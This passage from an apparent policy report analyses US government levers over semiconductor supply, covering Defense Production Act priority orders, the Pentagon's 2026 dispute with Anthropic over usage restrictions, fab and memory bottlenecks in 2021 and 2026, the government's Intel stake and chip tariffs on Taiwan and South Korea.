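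3M needed China's permission to export those masks, and the US could not use the Act to obtain it. Nvidia would similarly need Taiwan's permission to export processors from a warehouse there. Taiwan has little reason to hold up an ally's modest military order, but it would have more if the US had just told Nvidia to stop supplying Taiwanese companies.

### The 2021 demand for supply data

A government has to find out who has a scarce product before it can allocate it. In September 2021 a chip shortage had idled car plants, and the Commerce Department suspected that some buyers were hoarding chips. It asked chipmakers and their customers to report their inventories, order backlogs, delivery times and largest customers within 45 days. The request was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she would compel companies to answer if they did not cooperate. She was referring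 to the government's power under Title VII of the Act to demand information from businesses.

Companies and officials in Taiwan and South Korea worried about revealing trade secrets. A list of TSMC's customers and their orders would have been valuable to Intel, which was then trying to build up its own foundry business. TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix all replied by the deadline in November but withheld information about individual customers. The department, which received more than 150 responses, accepted this and never carried out the threat.

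In January 2022 the Commerce Department reported as its main finding that the typical buyer's stock of certain important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. This was evidence of a real shortage and gave little support to the idea that hoarding was the main cause. The department still lacked the customer-by-customer figures it would have needed to allocate chips itself.

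Raimondo's threat worked partly because foreign chipmakers want to stay on good terms with the US government. It is less clear what she could have done if they had refused. The Commerce Department could have demanded records from TSMC's American subsidiaries, but the order books in Taiwan would have been much harder to get.

### Can the Act compel a new product?

Most orders for AI chips would be for products the company already sells. The hardest recent question about Title I came from a dispute over AI software, in which the Pentagon wanted a product on terms the seller had rejected.

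Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, had a Pentagon contract that barred using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company agreed by that Friday.

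Rozenshtein distinguishes between two demands the Pentagon might have made of Anthropic, one to provide the same Claude without the contractual restrictions and the other to retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards.

The government has a reasonable argument for the first demand. Removing the restrictions on Claude would change only the terms of sale, not the model's capabilities, and the statute lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary or appropriate. The grounds for refusing an order would be a weak defence, since they appear in regulations and the Commerce Department can set them aside. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have gone further and hold that the government can use the Act to make companies accept orders for things they don't ordinarily make.

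Anthropic could answer that its usage restrictions are part of the service and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude, so the Pentagon was demanding a new product. Baker argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted the Act to cover such products. The Supreme Court has also become wary of presidents claiming sweeping economic powers under vague statutes, and had recently struck down many of Trump's tariffs. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation gives the government a slight advantage over the contract terms.

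A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product, although the government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused because Congress had never granted such a power. The FBI relied on a general law about court orders, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining would violate its freedom of speech, a question the courts have not settled.

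Under the narrower reading, the Pentagon could still buy any processor in Nvidia's catalogue, but it could not make Nvidia design a special military chip or make TSMC's Arizona fab produce memory. The broader reading would allow both orders, but the companies would still need the engineers, designs and machines to carry them out. The dispute over terms could matter more in practice. A chip designer that refused to sell for certain military uses would be in almost the same position as Anthropic.

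No court has decided between the two readings, because the Pentagon let its deadline pass without issuing an order under the Act. Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued in both California and Washington in March because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law and scheduled arguments for May. Both interim decisions concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier and did not address whether it may force one to sell.

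The two measures were also inconsistent. Hegseth had threatened to compel a company to supply its technology because it was essential to national defence, then treated the same company as a danger to the military. The threat may still have been useful to him, because a company that can't predict how a court will read the Act has a reason to settle. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

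### Expiry and reform

Title I expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), but it let most of the Act lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not place new rated contracts or add a rating to existing ones. Companies still had to fill the rated orders they had accepted earlier, and section 707 stayed in force because it has no expiry date. Haynes Boone thought agencies could arguably still place new rated orders under framework contracts that already had a rating. If Nvidia had held such a contract with the Pentagon, the lapse might have made little difference to the company.

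The earlier lapse coincided with the Gulf War, so in January 1991 President George H. W. Bush based military priority orders on the Selective Service Act, which Truman had left unused in 1952. That law does not expire, but it covers only military orders and is slower for large ones.

Congress ended the 2025 lapse with an extension to January 2026, followed by another to 30 September and a third in a stopgap funding law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of that law, moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the Senate passed the stopgap 90 to 6 in August, the House passed it 370 to 48 on 1 September, and Trump signed it the next day.

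The Act was therefore in force on 22 October, when Trump invoked it to increase the supply of petroleum. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reported that his memorandum authorised purchases and financial support. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) stated that up to $150 million was available for refineries under Title III of the Act. Title III pays companies to expand production and does not force them to accept orders, so news that a president has "invoked the Defense Production Act" often refers to a subsidy.

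A House bill, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. It would also delete the words "or appropriate" from Title I, so the President would have to deem an order necessary for national defence. This would give companies a slightly better argument in court, though judges would probably still defer to his judgement on what the military needs.

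The bill would put tighter limits on the President's power to control the civilian market, allowing its use only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency, and only for one year, with a possible 180-day extension. The emergency condition may not be much of an obstacle, since presidents often declare national emergencies. The time limit could matter more, because a shortage of AI chips might easily last longer than 18 months.

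Sources differ on how far these limits would go. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the emergency condition as applying to all of Title I, which would stop the Pentagon from placing routine rated orders outside an emergency. The bill's text, however, puts the condition in the subsection on civilian distribution, which suggests that ordinary priority orders could continue as before.

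The bill would also raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000 and let agencies waive their own regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If that term covered AI chips, an agency might be able to waive the rule that lets a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. The statute itself contains no such right, so the company would then have to rely on Baker's argument about what Congress meant.

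The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April. In June its sponsor, Warren Davidson, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. By mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. Unless Congress acts again by 11 December, the Pentagon will lose the power to place new orders under Title I. Nvidia would still have to deliver on any rated order it had accepted by then.

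## How quickly a chip factory can be redirected: the shortages of 2021 and 2026

A priority order can move the Pentagon to the front of the queue, but a fab has to change what it makes to produce extra chips. The first ones usually arrive after four to seven months if the fab already makes that chip, though one to two years is more realistic if the chip is new to it.

### Moving up the queue or making a different chip

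Machines build a chip in dozens of layers. For each layer, they coat the wafer, print a pattern on it with light and etch away the unwanted material. An advanced processor takes more than a thousand such steps. The patterns come from plates called masks. Each mask carries the design of one layer, so every chip design needs its own set.

The times below are rough industry figures, and they vary a lot between products.

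| Step | Typical time | More of an existing chip | A chip new to the fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the mix of wafers started | Days to a few weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Make a set of masks | Three to eight weeks | No | Yes |
| Run the wafers through the fab | About three months; up to five for the most complex chips | Yes | Yes, usually at least twice |
| Qualify the chip and the process | Three to twelve months | No | Yes |
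| Package, test and ship | About six weeks for a simple chip; about four months for an AI accelerator | Yes | Yes |

A factory can change its mix simply by starting the next wafers for one customer instead of another. Most wafers already in production can't be switched, because their lower layers carry the first customer's design. So the customer that loses its place keeps receiving chips for about three months, and the favoured customer gets no extra chips until then.

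A fab can hurry a few urgent wafers, known as hot lots, by putting them first at every machine. This can cut their time in the fab by as much as half, but it delays all other wafers, so it works only for a small share of production. Adding wafers to a nearly full fab also slows production of all of them. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, a job waits four times its processing time when the machine is busy 80% of the time, nine times at 90% and nineteen times at 95%. Real fabs do better because they have many machines of each type, but they also slow down sharply near full capacity.

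A new chip needs masks, which cost more than $10 million for an advanced design, and must then be qualified. To qualify it, engineers run a trial batch, check how many of the chips work, and test whether they last. One standard test runs chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and no government order can shorten it. If the trial batch reveals a design error, the designer needs new masks and another three months in the fab. Buyers then run their own tests. Carmakers need months to retest even a replacement memory part, according to The Investor's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron race to dominate automotive memory*.

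Moving a chip design from TSMC to Samsung usually takes a year or more, because their processes differ and the designer has to redo much of the layout. Converting a processor fab to memory would take even longer, because it would need many different machines. A government that seized TSMC's Arizona fab could reprioritize its processor production within weeks, but could not turn it into a source of HBM.

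### Car chips in 2021

Carmakers cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed their plants, and foundries sold the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. Car sales recovered within months, but carmakers then had to wait behind those customers for chips.

In January 2021 Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart, Wang Mei-hua, asking for help getting more car chips from TSMC. The US, Japan and the European Union made similar requests. Wang spoke to TSMC and other Taiwanese foundries, and TSMC promised to put car chips first if it could free up capacity. In May US Commerce Secretary Raimondo said she was trying to get TSMC to prioritise American carmakers. These were all requests, but Senators Rubio and Coons argued in *Letter to President Joe Biden* that Biden should go further and use the Defense Production Act. They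 were thinking of American production capacity, which takes years to build.

TSMC was well placed to help. The research firm IHS Markit estimated that TSMC made about 70% of the world's car microcontrollers, the small processors that run things like brakes and windows. It therefore already had the masks and the qualified processes. Cars brought in only about 3% of its revenue, so it could greatly increase supply to carmakers with a small shift in its production. The company planned to make 60% more microcontrollers in 2021 than in 2020, or about 30% more than in 2019.

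Even so, the shortage eased slowly. In May, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, expected the company to catch up with customers' minimum needs by the end of June, five months after Altmaier's letter. He warned that this would not end the shortage because car chips took seven to eight months to pass through the supply chain. Some of the delay came from later production steps in other countries. Many companies package and test their chips in Malaysia, and Leonard (2021), in *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data*, reported that Covid outbreaks had shut chip plants there and in Vietnam.

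The US Commerce Department published its findings in January 2022, a year after the first requests. *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need* reported that buyers' stocks had fallen to less than five days' supply and that demand was 17% higher than in 2019. The vast majority of fabs were running at more than 90% of capacity, and the industry expected demand to exceed supply for another six months. The department said carmakers had built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected.

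A fab running at 90% of capacity can produce only 11% more by going to 100%, and no fab can sustain that for long. Governments that wanted more car chips in 2021 were therefore mostly asking foundries to supply other customers less.

They also had trouble working out who really needed chips. Raimondo told Leonard about allegations that some buyers were ordering two or three times what they needed. A government that shared out chips in proportion to orders would have rewarded those buyers, which helps explain why Raimondo threatened to compel companies to hand over supply data.

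US makers of computer-controlled machine tools got a priority rating for chips in May 2022. But a draft letter from that November, published by the Office of Senator Cortez Masto, warned that they faced shutdowns from the second quarter of 2023 because their US distributors could not supply enough chips. The rating probably didn't help much because the distributors were short of chips themselves, and it did not bind the foreign fabs that could have made more.

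Some buyers found it faster to change their own products. Tesla developed 19 new versions of its cars' electronic controllers so it could use chips that were easier to get, and General Motors sold some cars without heated seats.

### Why more wafers may add no accelerators

Car microcontrollers are simple to finish once the wafers are done. An AI accelerator also needs HBM and advanced packaging, so the number a company can make is the smallest of three limits. An Nvidia Blackwell contains two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, which gives:

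**accelerators = the smallest of (good dies ÷ 2), (HBM stacks ÷ 8) and packaging slots**

Take the following monthly figures, all of them assumed:

- The foundry starts 10,000 processor wafers with 60 dies each. If 70% of the dies work, that makes 420,000 good dies.
- Memory companies deliver 2 million HBM stacks.
- The packaging lines can assemble 180,000 accelerators, and none fail in the process.

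| What the government orders | Good dies are enough for | HBM is enough for | Packaging slots | Accelerators made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 210,000 | 250,000 | 180,000 | **180,000** |
| Twice the wafer starts | 420,000 | 250,000 | 180,000 | **180,000** |
| Twice the wafer starts and packaging | 420,000 | 250,000 | 360,000 | **250,000** |
| Twice the wafer starts, packaging and HBM | 420,000 | 500,000 | 360,000 | **360,000** |

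Doubling the wafer starts adds no accelerators and raises the number of unused dies from 60,000 to 480,000 a month. If the extra 10,000 wafers would otherwise have become phone processors, at an assumed 500 per wafer, phone makers would lose 5 million processors a month. The spare dies would be useful if new packaging lines were about to open, though Nvidia might have a newer design by then.

Doubling the packaging as well raises output by only 39%, because memory then becomes the limit. Doubling accelerator output requires more from all three groups of suppliers, which are largely in different countries. The scarcest input can also change within months, so an order that was sensible when issued may soon be useless.

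Real fabs may well resemble the second row, because in 2025 the big AI chip designers already took nearly all of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only a small share of its advanced dies.

### Memory in 2026

Memory became the scarce input across the electronics industry in 2026. SEMI's *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), a letter to the US government from the chip industry's main trade association, explained that memory makers were moving wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. A gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area as one of ordinary DRAM, so phone and computer makers lose about three gigabytes for every one that AI companies gain.

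Switching from ordinary memory to HBM is about as easy as a large conversion gets, since HBM is a kind of DRAM and the same fabs can make much of it. But a company still needs a separate die design and stacking equipment, and a finished stack takes more than five months to make. Switching back would also take months.

Goldman Sachs expected 2026 supply to fall short of demand by 4.9% for DRAM and 5.1% for HBM, the widest gaps since 2011, according to Zheng (2026), *存储芯片短缺持续 国内产业链深度受益*. It attributed more than half of DRAM demand to AI servers. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 90–95% in the first quarter alone, even though the expected shortfall was only about 5%. A carmaker would rather pay double for a memory chip than leave a car unfinished. The figures also suggest that a government able to redirect a few per cent of output could make a real difference to hospitals or carmakers.

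Long-term contracts make that harder. Samsung will probably enter 2027 with about 80% of its planned memory production under contract, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged memory* (2026). Nanya, a smaller Taiwanese memory maker, has committed half its capacity, and Money Today (2026) reported that its contracts now run for at least two years instead of one. Not all of this is for AI. SEMI noted that memory makers also use such contracts to reserve supply for other critical industries. Still, a government that redirected the output would break existing contracts, and a foreign court might hold the chipmaker liable.

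Phone makers were among the first to lose supply. The shortage ended ten quarters of growth in smartphone sales and hurt budget brands most, according to Caixin's *Memory Chip Shortage Widens Divide in Smartphone Market* (2026). In July the Chinese phone makers Oppo and Vivo refused Samsung's latest memory prices. TechNode's *Report says Oppo and Vivo decline Samsung Electronics Q3 2026 memory price* (2026) said this was unlikely to ease the shortage, partly because Nvidia's server processors now use the same type of memory as phones. A letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) said there would be 22% fewer phones under $400 for the rest of 2026 and 2027.

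Carmakers had trouble as well, with one common type of car memory costing about 70% more in January 2026 than a year earlier (S&P Global, 2026). NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026), signed by nine US trade groups, also lists makers of medical devices, telecoms companies and federal contractors, especially small ones, among those affected. Even the technology giants were struggling to get enough memory from Samsung and SK hynix in late November, according to The Korea Daily's *Memory Semiconductor Shortage* (2026).

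### What governments did about the memory shortage

No government appears to have publicly ordered a memory maker to move supply from AI companies to other users, though a US senator and the nine trade groups asked for something close to it. In April, *Moreno Calls to Restrict Sale of Memory Chips Abroad* (Office of Senator Bernie Moreno, 2026) relayed warnings from carmakers in Ohio that plants could stop as early as May. Its headline called for limits on exports until US carmakers had all they needed, but the letter asked only that the Commerce Department work with Micron, Samsung and SK hynix to supply them fully. The trade groups urged the government to make sure that memory capacity served every part of the market.

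The US had one good candidate for an order, Micron's plant in Manassas, Virginia. Samsung and SK hynix make no memory in the US. The Manassas plant makes the older types of memory that most cars use, so moving carmakers up its queue would need no new masks or foreign permission. But a priority rating has to serve an approved defence programme, and family cars would be hard to fit into one.

SEMI advised against intervention, arguing that measures that distort prices or companies' capacity decisions could make things worse. Its members profit from high prices, but the argument has some force over several years, because high prices pay for new fabs. SEMI expected spending on equipment for memory fabs to rise 29% in 2026, to $52 billion. The argument is weaker for 2027, because little new capacity can open by then whatever the price. For now, high prices mostly determine who gets the memory.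 AEI's *Financial Markets Are Sounding the Alarm on Memory Chips* pointed out that AI companies can outbid carmakers, medical device makers and defence contractors.

By January, the US required exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that American customers had priority, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to the Department of Commerce on DRAM Shortages and Export Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, worried that Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 could still use up scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rule lets officials influence who gets finished accelerators, but not what memory makers produce.

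China's government was more directly involved. Officials summoned the country's two main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, for a second time to ask for "strategic support", according to Han's *China intervenes in memory supply; Apple outpaces local smartphone vendors*. In public, the government used softer language, describing plans to "encourage" investment and "guide" memory companies (GMT8 Press, *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology responds to the rise*, 2026). Chinese companies may treat such guidance as an instruction, so the lack of a published order doesn't prove that they were free to refuse.

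South Korea's government has the most memory within its reach, but its plans dealt mainly with the effects on consumers. It intended to monitor prices and give recycled computers to people in need, according to Tom's Hardware's *Korean government to take action over soaring DRAM costs*. Eastmoney's *AI芯片企业呼吁韩国构建本土内存供应链* (2026) reported that the science ministry met AI chip companies on 23 November because the companies were worried about getting enough memory and other parts.

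Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK hynix's parent company, said in July that foreign governments were already intervening on behalf of their industries and would soon put pressure on each other. He also said that customers wanted 60–100% more AI memory in 2027, when no company would open meaningful new capacity (Moon, 2026, *South Korea's SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical*). Some of those requests may be inflated, as some were in 2021. But Samsung and SK hynix expect the shortage to last for years, partly because memory is getting harder to make (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

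### Missiles and training clusters

Ordinary military demand for chips is small. Common estimates put the US military's share of the world market at 1% or 2%. A Javelin anti-tank missile contains more than 200 chips, so 10,000 missiles need about 2 million. Assuming a wafer yields 2,000 such chips, they take about 1,000 wafers, which is as many as a large fab starts in a day. Many weapons also use old chip designs, made on production lines that AI companies don't need.

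An order for a large AI training cluster is very different. A cluster of 500,000 Blackwell accelerators, roughly what a gigawatt of electricity can run, would need about 24,000 advanced processor wafers at the 42 good dies per wafer assumed above. Packaging the accelerators, at nine per packaging wafer, would take up nearly two weeks of output at TSMC's target capacity.

The effect on memory is larger. Each accelerator carries 192 gigabytes of HBM, which uses as much wafer area as 576 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. In Nvidia's standard servers, each accelerator also comes with about 240 gigabytes of the type of memory used in phones. If a phone has 8 gigabytes, the cluster uses capacity that could have made memory for about 51 million phones, roughly 4% of a normal year's sales.

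The Pentagon could therefore use ordinary priority orders to protect its missile programmes from the memory shortage with little effect on civilian buyers, provided the chips came from suppliers that US law can reach. A training cluster of its own would affect civilian users much more, because it would take about five weeks of Nvidia's forecast 2026 output. If the Pentagon instead wanted accelerators beyond that output, much of the memory for them would have to be diverted from phones, computers and cars.

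## The US stake in Intel and the tariff pressure on TSMC and Samsung

The US government can use a priority order to decide who gets a fab's chips, but not to bring a fab to the US. To bring fabs to the US, President Trump's administration has relied on withheld grants and threatened tariffs. In August 2025 it obtained about 10% of Intel without using any power to seize property. It has also pressed TSMC and Samsung to build plants in the US or pay to import their chips. The companies have promised a lot of money, but the known terms don't let the government decide what a fab makes.

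### How the government got its Intel shares

Intel was the only company that both developed and made the most advanced processors in the US. By the summer of 2025 it had few outside customers for its fabs and had repeatedly delayed a new plant in Ohio. President Joe Biden's administration had awarded it nearly $8 billion under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which pays companies to build chip plants in the US, but Intel had so far received only $2.2 billion of that money. The Defense Department had awarded it about $3 billion more for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

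The terms of CHIPS grants gave the government some leverage over recipients. The Commerce Department paid in instalments as companies met construction and production targets, and could reclaim money from those that fell short. Harrell notes that companies receiving more than $150 million also had to share profits above their forecasts. The Act barred recipients from substantially expanding advanced production in China for ten years. The government could use these terms to penalise a company for building too little or in the wrong country, but they did not require it to serve particular customers.

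On 7 August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump in the Oval Office four days later. The Commerce Department then demanded shares in Intel. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes the exchange using documents from a shareholder lawsuit. According to Intel's notes of the call, David Shapiro, a lawyer at the department, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could say no, but warned of consequences he could not predict. He also advised Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

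Intel's board found the proposed terms unattractive, according to its minutes, but approved the deal two days later, on 22 August. Intel announced that the government would buy $8.9 billion of its shares, using $5.7 billion in CHIPS grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave. The government got 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake. Trump said the US had paid nothing for the shares.

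### What the shares allow

The government can't use the shares to direct production. It has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters, even when other shareholders object. If it wanted Intel to make a military AI chip before a commercial one, it would have to place a priority order, which it could have done before it owned any shares.

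The government also received a warrant, a right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share within five years. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its own foundry business falls below 51%. At Intel's share price of about $55 in early November 2026, using it would have cost the other shareholders roughly $8 billion. The warrant therefore gives Intel a strong reason to keep its fabs, though it doesn't give the company a reason to run them in any particular way.

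The government gave up some leverage. It dropped its rights to reclaim the $2.2 billion Intel had already received and to share in unexpected profits. It also released Intel from its obligations under the CHIPS award, as far as the law allowed. Intel must still supply secure chips to the Defense Department under the Secure Enclave contract, which gives the government a more direct claim on Intel's output than the shares do.

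The size of the stake had not changed by November 2026, but its value had fallen from about $61 billion in June to $24 billion in early November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026).

Informal influence is harder to measure. Intel may well want to please a president whose government holds a tenth of its shares and who can recommend it to customers, but he can influence a board without a shareholder's voting power. In November 2026, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive a day after Trump publicly called for it (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The board cited its own discussions and an assessment involving senior government officials, so it is hard to tell how much Trump's post mattered.

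### Was the deal legal?

Unlike the steel companies in *Youngstown*, Intel formally consented, which is the government's best protection. In contract law a threat can make an agreement void, but a company has to show that the threat was improper and left it no reasonable alternative, which large companies with good lawyers rarely manage to do.

A company might do better with a constitutional argument. The Supreme Court does not let the government require someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. In *Koontz* (2013), it applied this rule to a Florida water agency that had refused a landowner a permit because he would not pay for work on public land. Intel could have argued that the government was withholding promised grants to obtain its shares without compensation. The government would have replied that it may attach conditions to its own money.

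It is less clear that the CHIPS Act allowed the deal. The Act mentions grants and loans but neither authorises nor forbids taking shares. In 2022, the Senate did not adopt an amendment proposed by Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren that would have required shares or warrants from recipients. But Congress gave the Commerce Department broad freedom to make contracts "on such terms as it may determine appropriate". Harrell thinks the deal probably complies with the letter of the Act but violates its spirit. Congress wanted to pay for new plants, but the department paid Intel faster and released it from obligations to build them.

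Two other objections are weaker. The first is that the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 requires Congress's approval before an agency acquires a company to act on the government's behalf, but a passive 9.9% stake hardly gives Intel that role. The second is that the Supreme Court distrusts claims of sweeping economic power based on vague laws. This objection would be stronger if the government demanded shares from every company that needed a grant or a licence.

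Harrell named three parties that might take such objections to court even though Intel had agreed: a company that lost a grant because it refused to hand over shares, a competitor, and a shareholder whose stake had shrunk. In Intel's case, a shareholder sued first. Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) lists Intel, its directors, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his department as defendants in the suit, which moved to a federal court in Delaware in April 2026.

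Richard Paisner, the shareholder, alleges that the board "caved to the government's extortion". Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. Both sides may be partly right, since a board can bargain over the details of a deal it is afraid to refuse. The defendants have asked the judge to dismiss the case, and he will hear their arguments on 10 December.

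How much Intel's other shareholders lost depends on whether the company would have received the $8.9 billion in grants anyway. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement, which made the government's stake worth about $10.7 billion. If Intel would have received the grants anyway, the other shareholders gave up the full $10.7 billion and got nothing in return. If Intel was going to miss its targets and lose the grants, it sold new shares at a 17% discount, which cost them about $1.9 billion. Harrell finds it plausible that Intel could not have met its commitments, which would put the loss nearer $1.9 billion.

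The Paisner suit may fail on procedure even if the deal was unlawful, because courts often refuse to hear shareholders who complain about harm to the whole company. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or the government might find the deal unauthorised or void.

### The case for and against the stake

Supporters argue that taxpayers who finance a risky company should share in its success. Sanders, who rarely agrees with Trump, welcomed the stake for this reason. In early November, after losing 60% of its value, the stake was still worth nearly three times the $8.9 billion investment. The deal also gave Intel cash when it needed it. A month after the deal, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in the company, which the government's backing may have made easier.

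The main criticism is that the government exchanged a promise of fabs for shares in Intel. A rising share price makes the Treasury richer but doesn't increase chip production. In 2022, Biden's officials considered asking for shares in return for grants, but most chipmakers would have refused and kept building in Asia. Because the government is both an owner and a regulator, it also has a reason to steer orders to Intel even when TSMC or Samsung would do the work better.

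The stake could also hurt Intel abroad. In August 2025, the company told investors that it earned 76% of its revenue outside the US, and warned that having the US government as a large shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws or cost it grants from other governments. China, its largest market, could treat it as partly state-owned and tell officials to buy from other companies.

### Demands on TSMC and Samsung

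Lutnick considered asking other recipients of CHIPS money for shares too, including TSMC and Samsung. TSMC's executives reportedly discussed handing back their subsidies if he did. TSMC's annual profit was several times its $6.6 billion award, so it could easily afford to refuse. Within days, an administration official indicated that companies expanding in the US would not have to give up shares. Intel had needed the money, which largely explains why only Intel gave in.

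Officials had also explored having TSMC help run Intel's fabs. TSMC approached Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom in early 2025 about a joint venture, but it was never formed. TSMC and Intel use different machines and processes, and TSMC would have been teaching a rival.

In September 2025 Lutnick went further, saying he wanted the US to make half of the chips it needs and had proposed this to Taiwan. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, answered that her negotiators had never discussed such a split and would not accept it. The administration was also reportedly planning a one-to-one rule, under which a company would have to match every chip its customers imported with one made in the US, or pay a tariff. A company that pledged to build a fab would get credit for the fab's future output and could keep importing in the meantime.

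A one-to-one rule would be hard to apply to chips. If officials counted chips, a company could offset an AI accelerator worth $30,000 with a power chip worth 30 cents. Counting by value would be harder to evade, but a company could then set the prices it charges its own subsidiaries to suit the rule. Most chips also enter the US inside phones, cars and servers, whose makers often don't know where each chip came from.

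### The chip tariff in force

In August 2025, Trump threatened a tariff of about 100% on chips, with an exemption for companies that built plants in the US. The tariff that took effect in January 2026 was much milder. Its legal basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that the Commerce Department finds a threat to national security.

The US semiconductor tariff is 25% and applies only to processors within certain ranges of computing power and memory bandwidth. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists seven exceptions: data centres, repairs, research, startups, public bodies, consumer electronics and civil industry. The data-centre exception alone covers most AI accelerators that Americans buy. An important group still covered by the tariff is Nvidia's H200s that pass through the US on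 their way to China. Trump had asked for a 25% share of those sales, and because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, an import tariff was a convenient way to collect it.

The US imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units between January and June 2026, and importers paid hardly any tariff on them, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). At the full 25%, they would have owed about $36 billion. The Commerce Department was due to review the data-centre exception by 1 July but had not published its report by late August.

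Ending that exception would hurt the companies the administration most wants to help. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, estimated that it would cost the US economy $90 billion a year, eliminate 243,000 jobs, and lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned data-centre capacity. These companies would pay the tariff, so they had an incentive to publish a large figure. But some economic harm is plausible, because no American plant could replace the imports for years.

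The US was still threatening the broader tariff. Lutnick said in September 2026 that the government was looking to impose one and would exempt companies that commit to making chips in the US, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. In November, the US Trade Representative published new tariffs against countries it accuses of producing too much. These tariffs excluded chips because Section 232 already covers them, even though the US had named chips as one of South Korea's problem industries, 안 (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*.

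Trump had based his general tariffs on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this law does not authorise tariffs, because the power to "regulate" imports in an emergency does not include the power to tax them. The ruling did not affect Section 232, so the chip tariff survived. But it makes it riskier for a president to use the words "direct and compel" in the emergency law to dictate what a foreign-owned fab makes, because the Court was unwilling to find a large power in a few general words.

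### The terms for Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan reached its agreement in January 2026. Its companies promised at least $250 billion of investment in US chip, AI and energy projects, including $100 billion that TSMC had announced the year before. Its government promised credit guarantees for another $250 billion. In return, the US cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15% and promised Taiwanese chipmakers relief from Section 232 tariffs.

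The relief is a softer version of the one-to-one rule. While a company is building a US fab, it may import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff. Once the fab is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times. Suppose TSMC opens new US fabs that make 100,000 wafers a month and imports chips equivalent to another 150,000 wafers a month. The US plants would then supply 40% of the total, compared with 50% under a one-to-one rule. TSMC could still import more if it paid a tariff on the excess.

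Lutnick said the aim was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the US. Cheng called that impossible, because the industry depends on a network of suppliers that has grown around TSMC over decades. The agreement is consistent with her view in one respect, since it includes a sum of money and an import quota but no deadline for Taiwan to move anything.

In 2025, South Korea promised $350 billion, of which $150 billion was for shipbuilding. It agreed to pay the other $200 billion in cash, at no more than $20 billion a year, because its government feared that faster payments would weaken its currency. The US promised South Korea chip tariffs no worse than those for any country with at least as much chip trade, which in practice means Taiwan.

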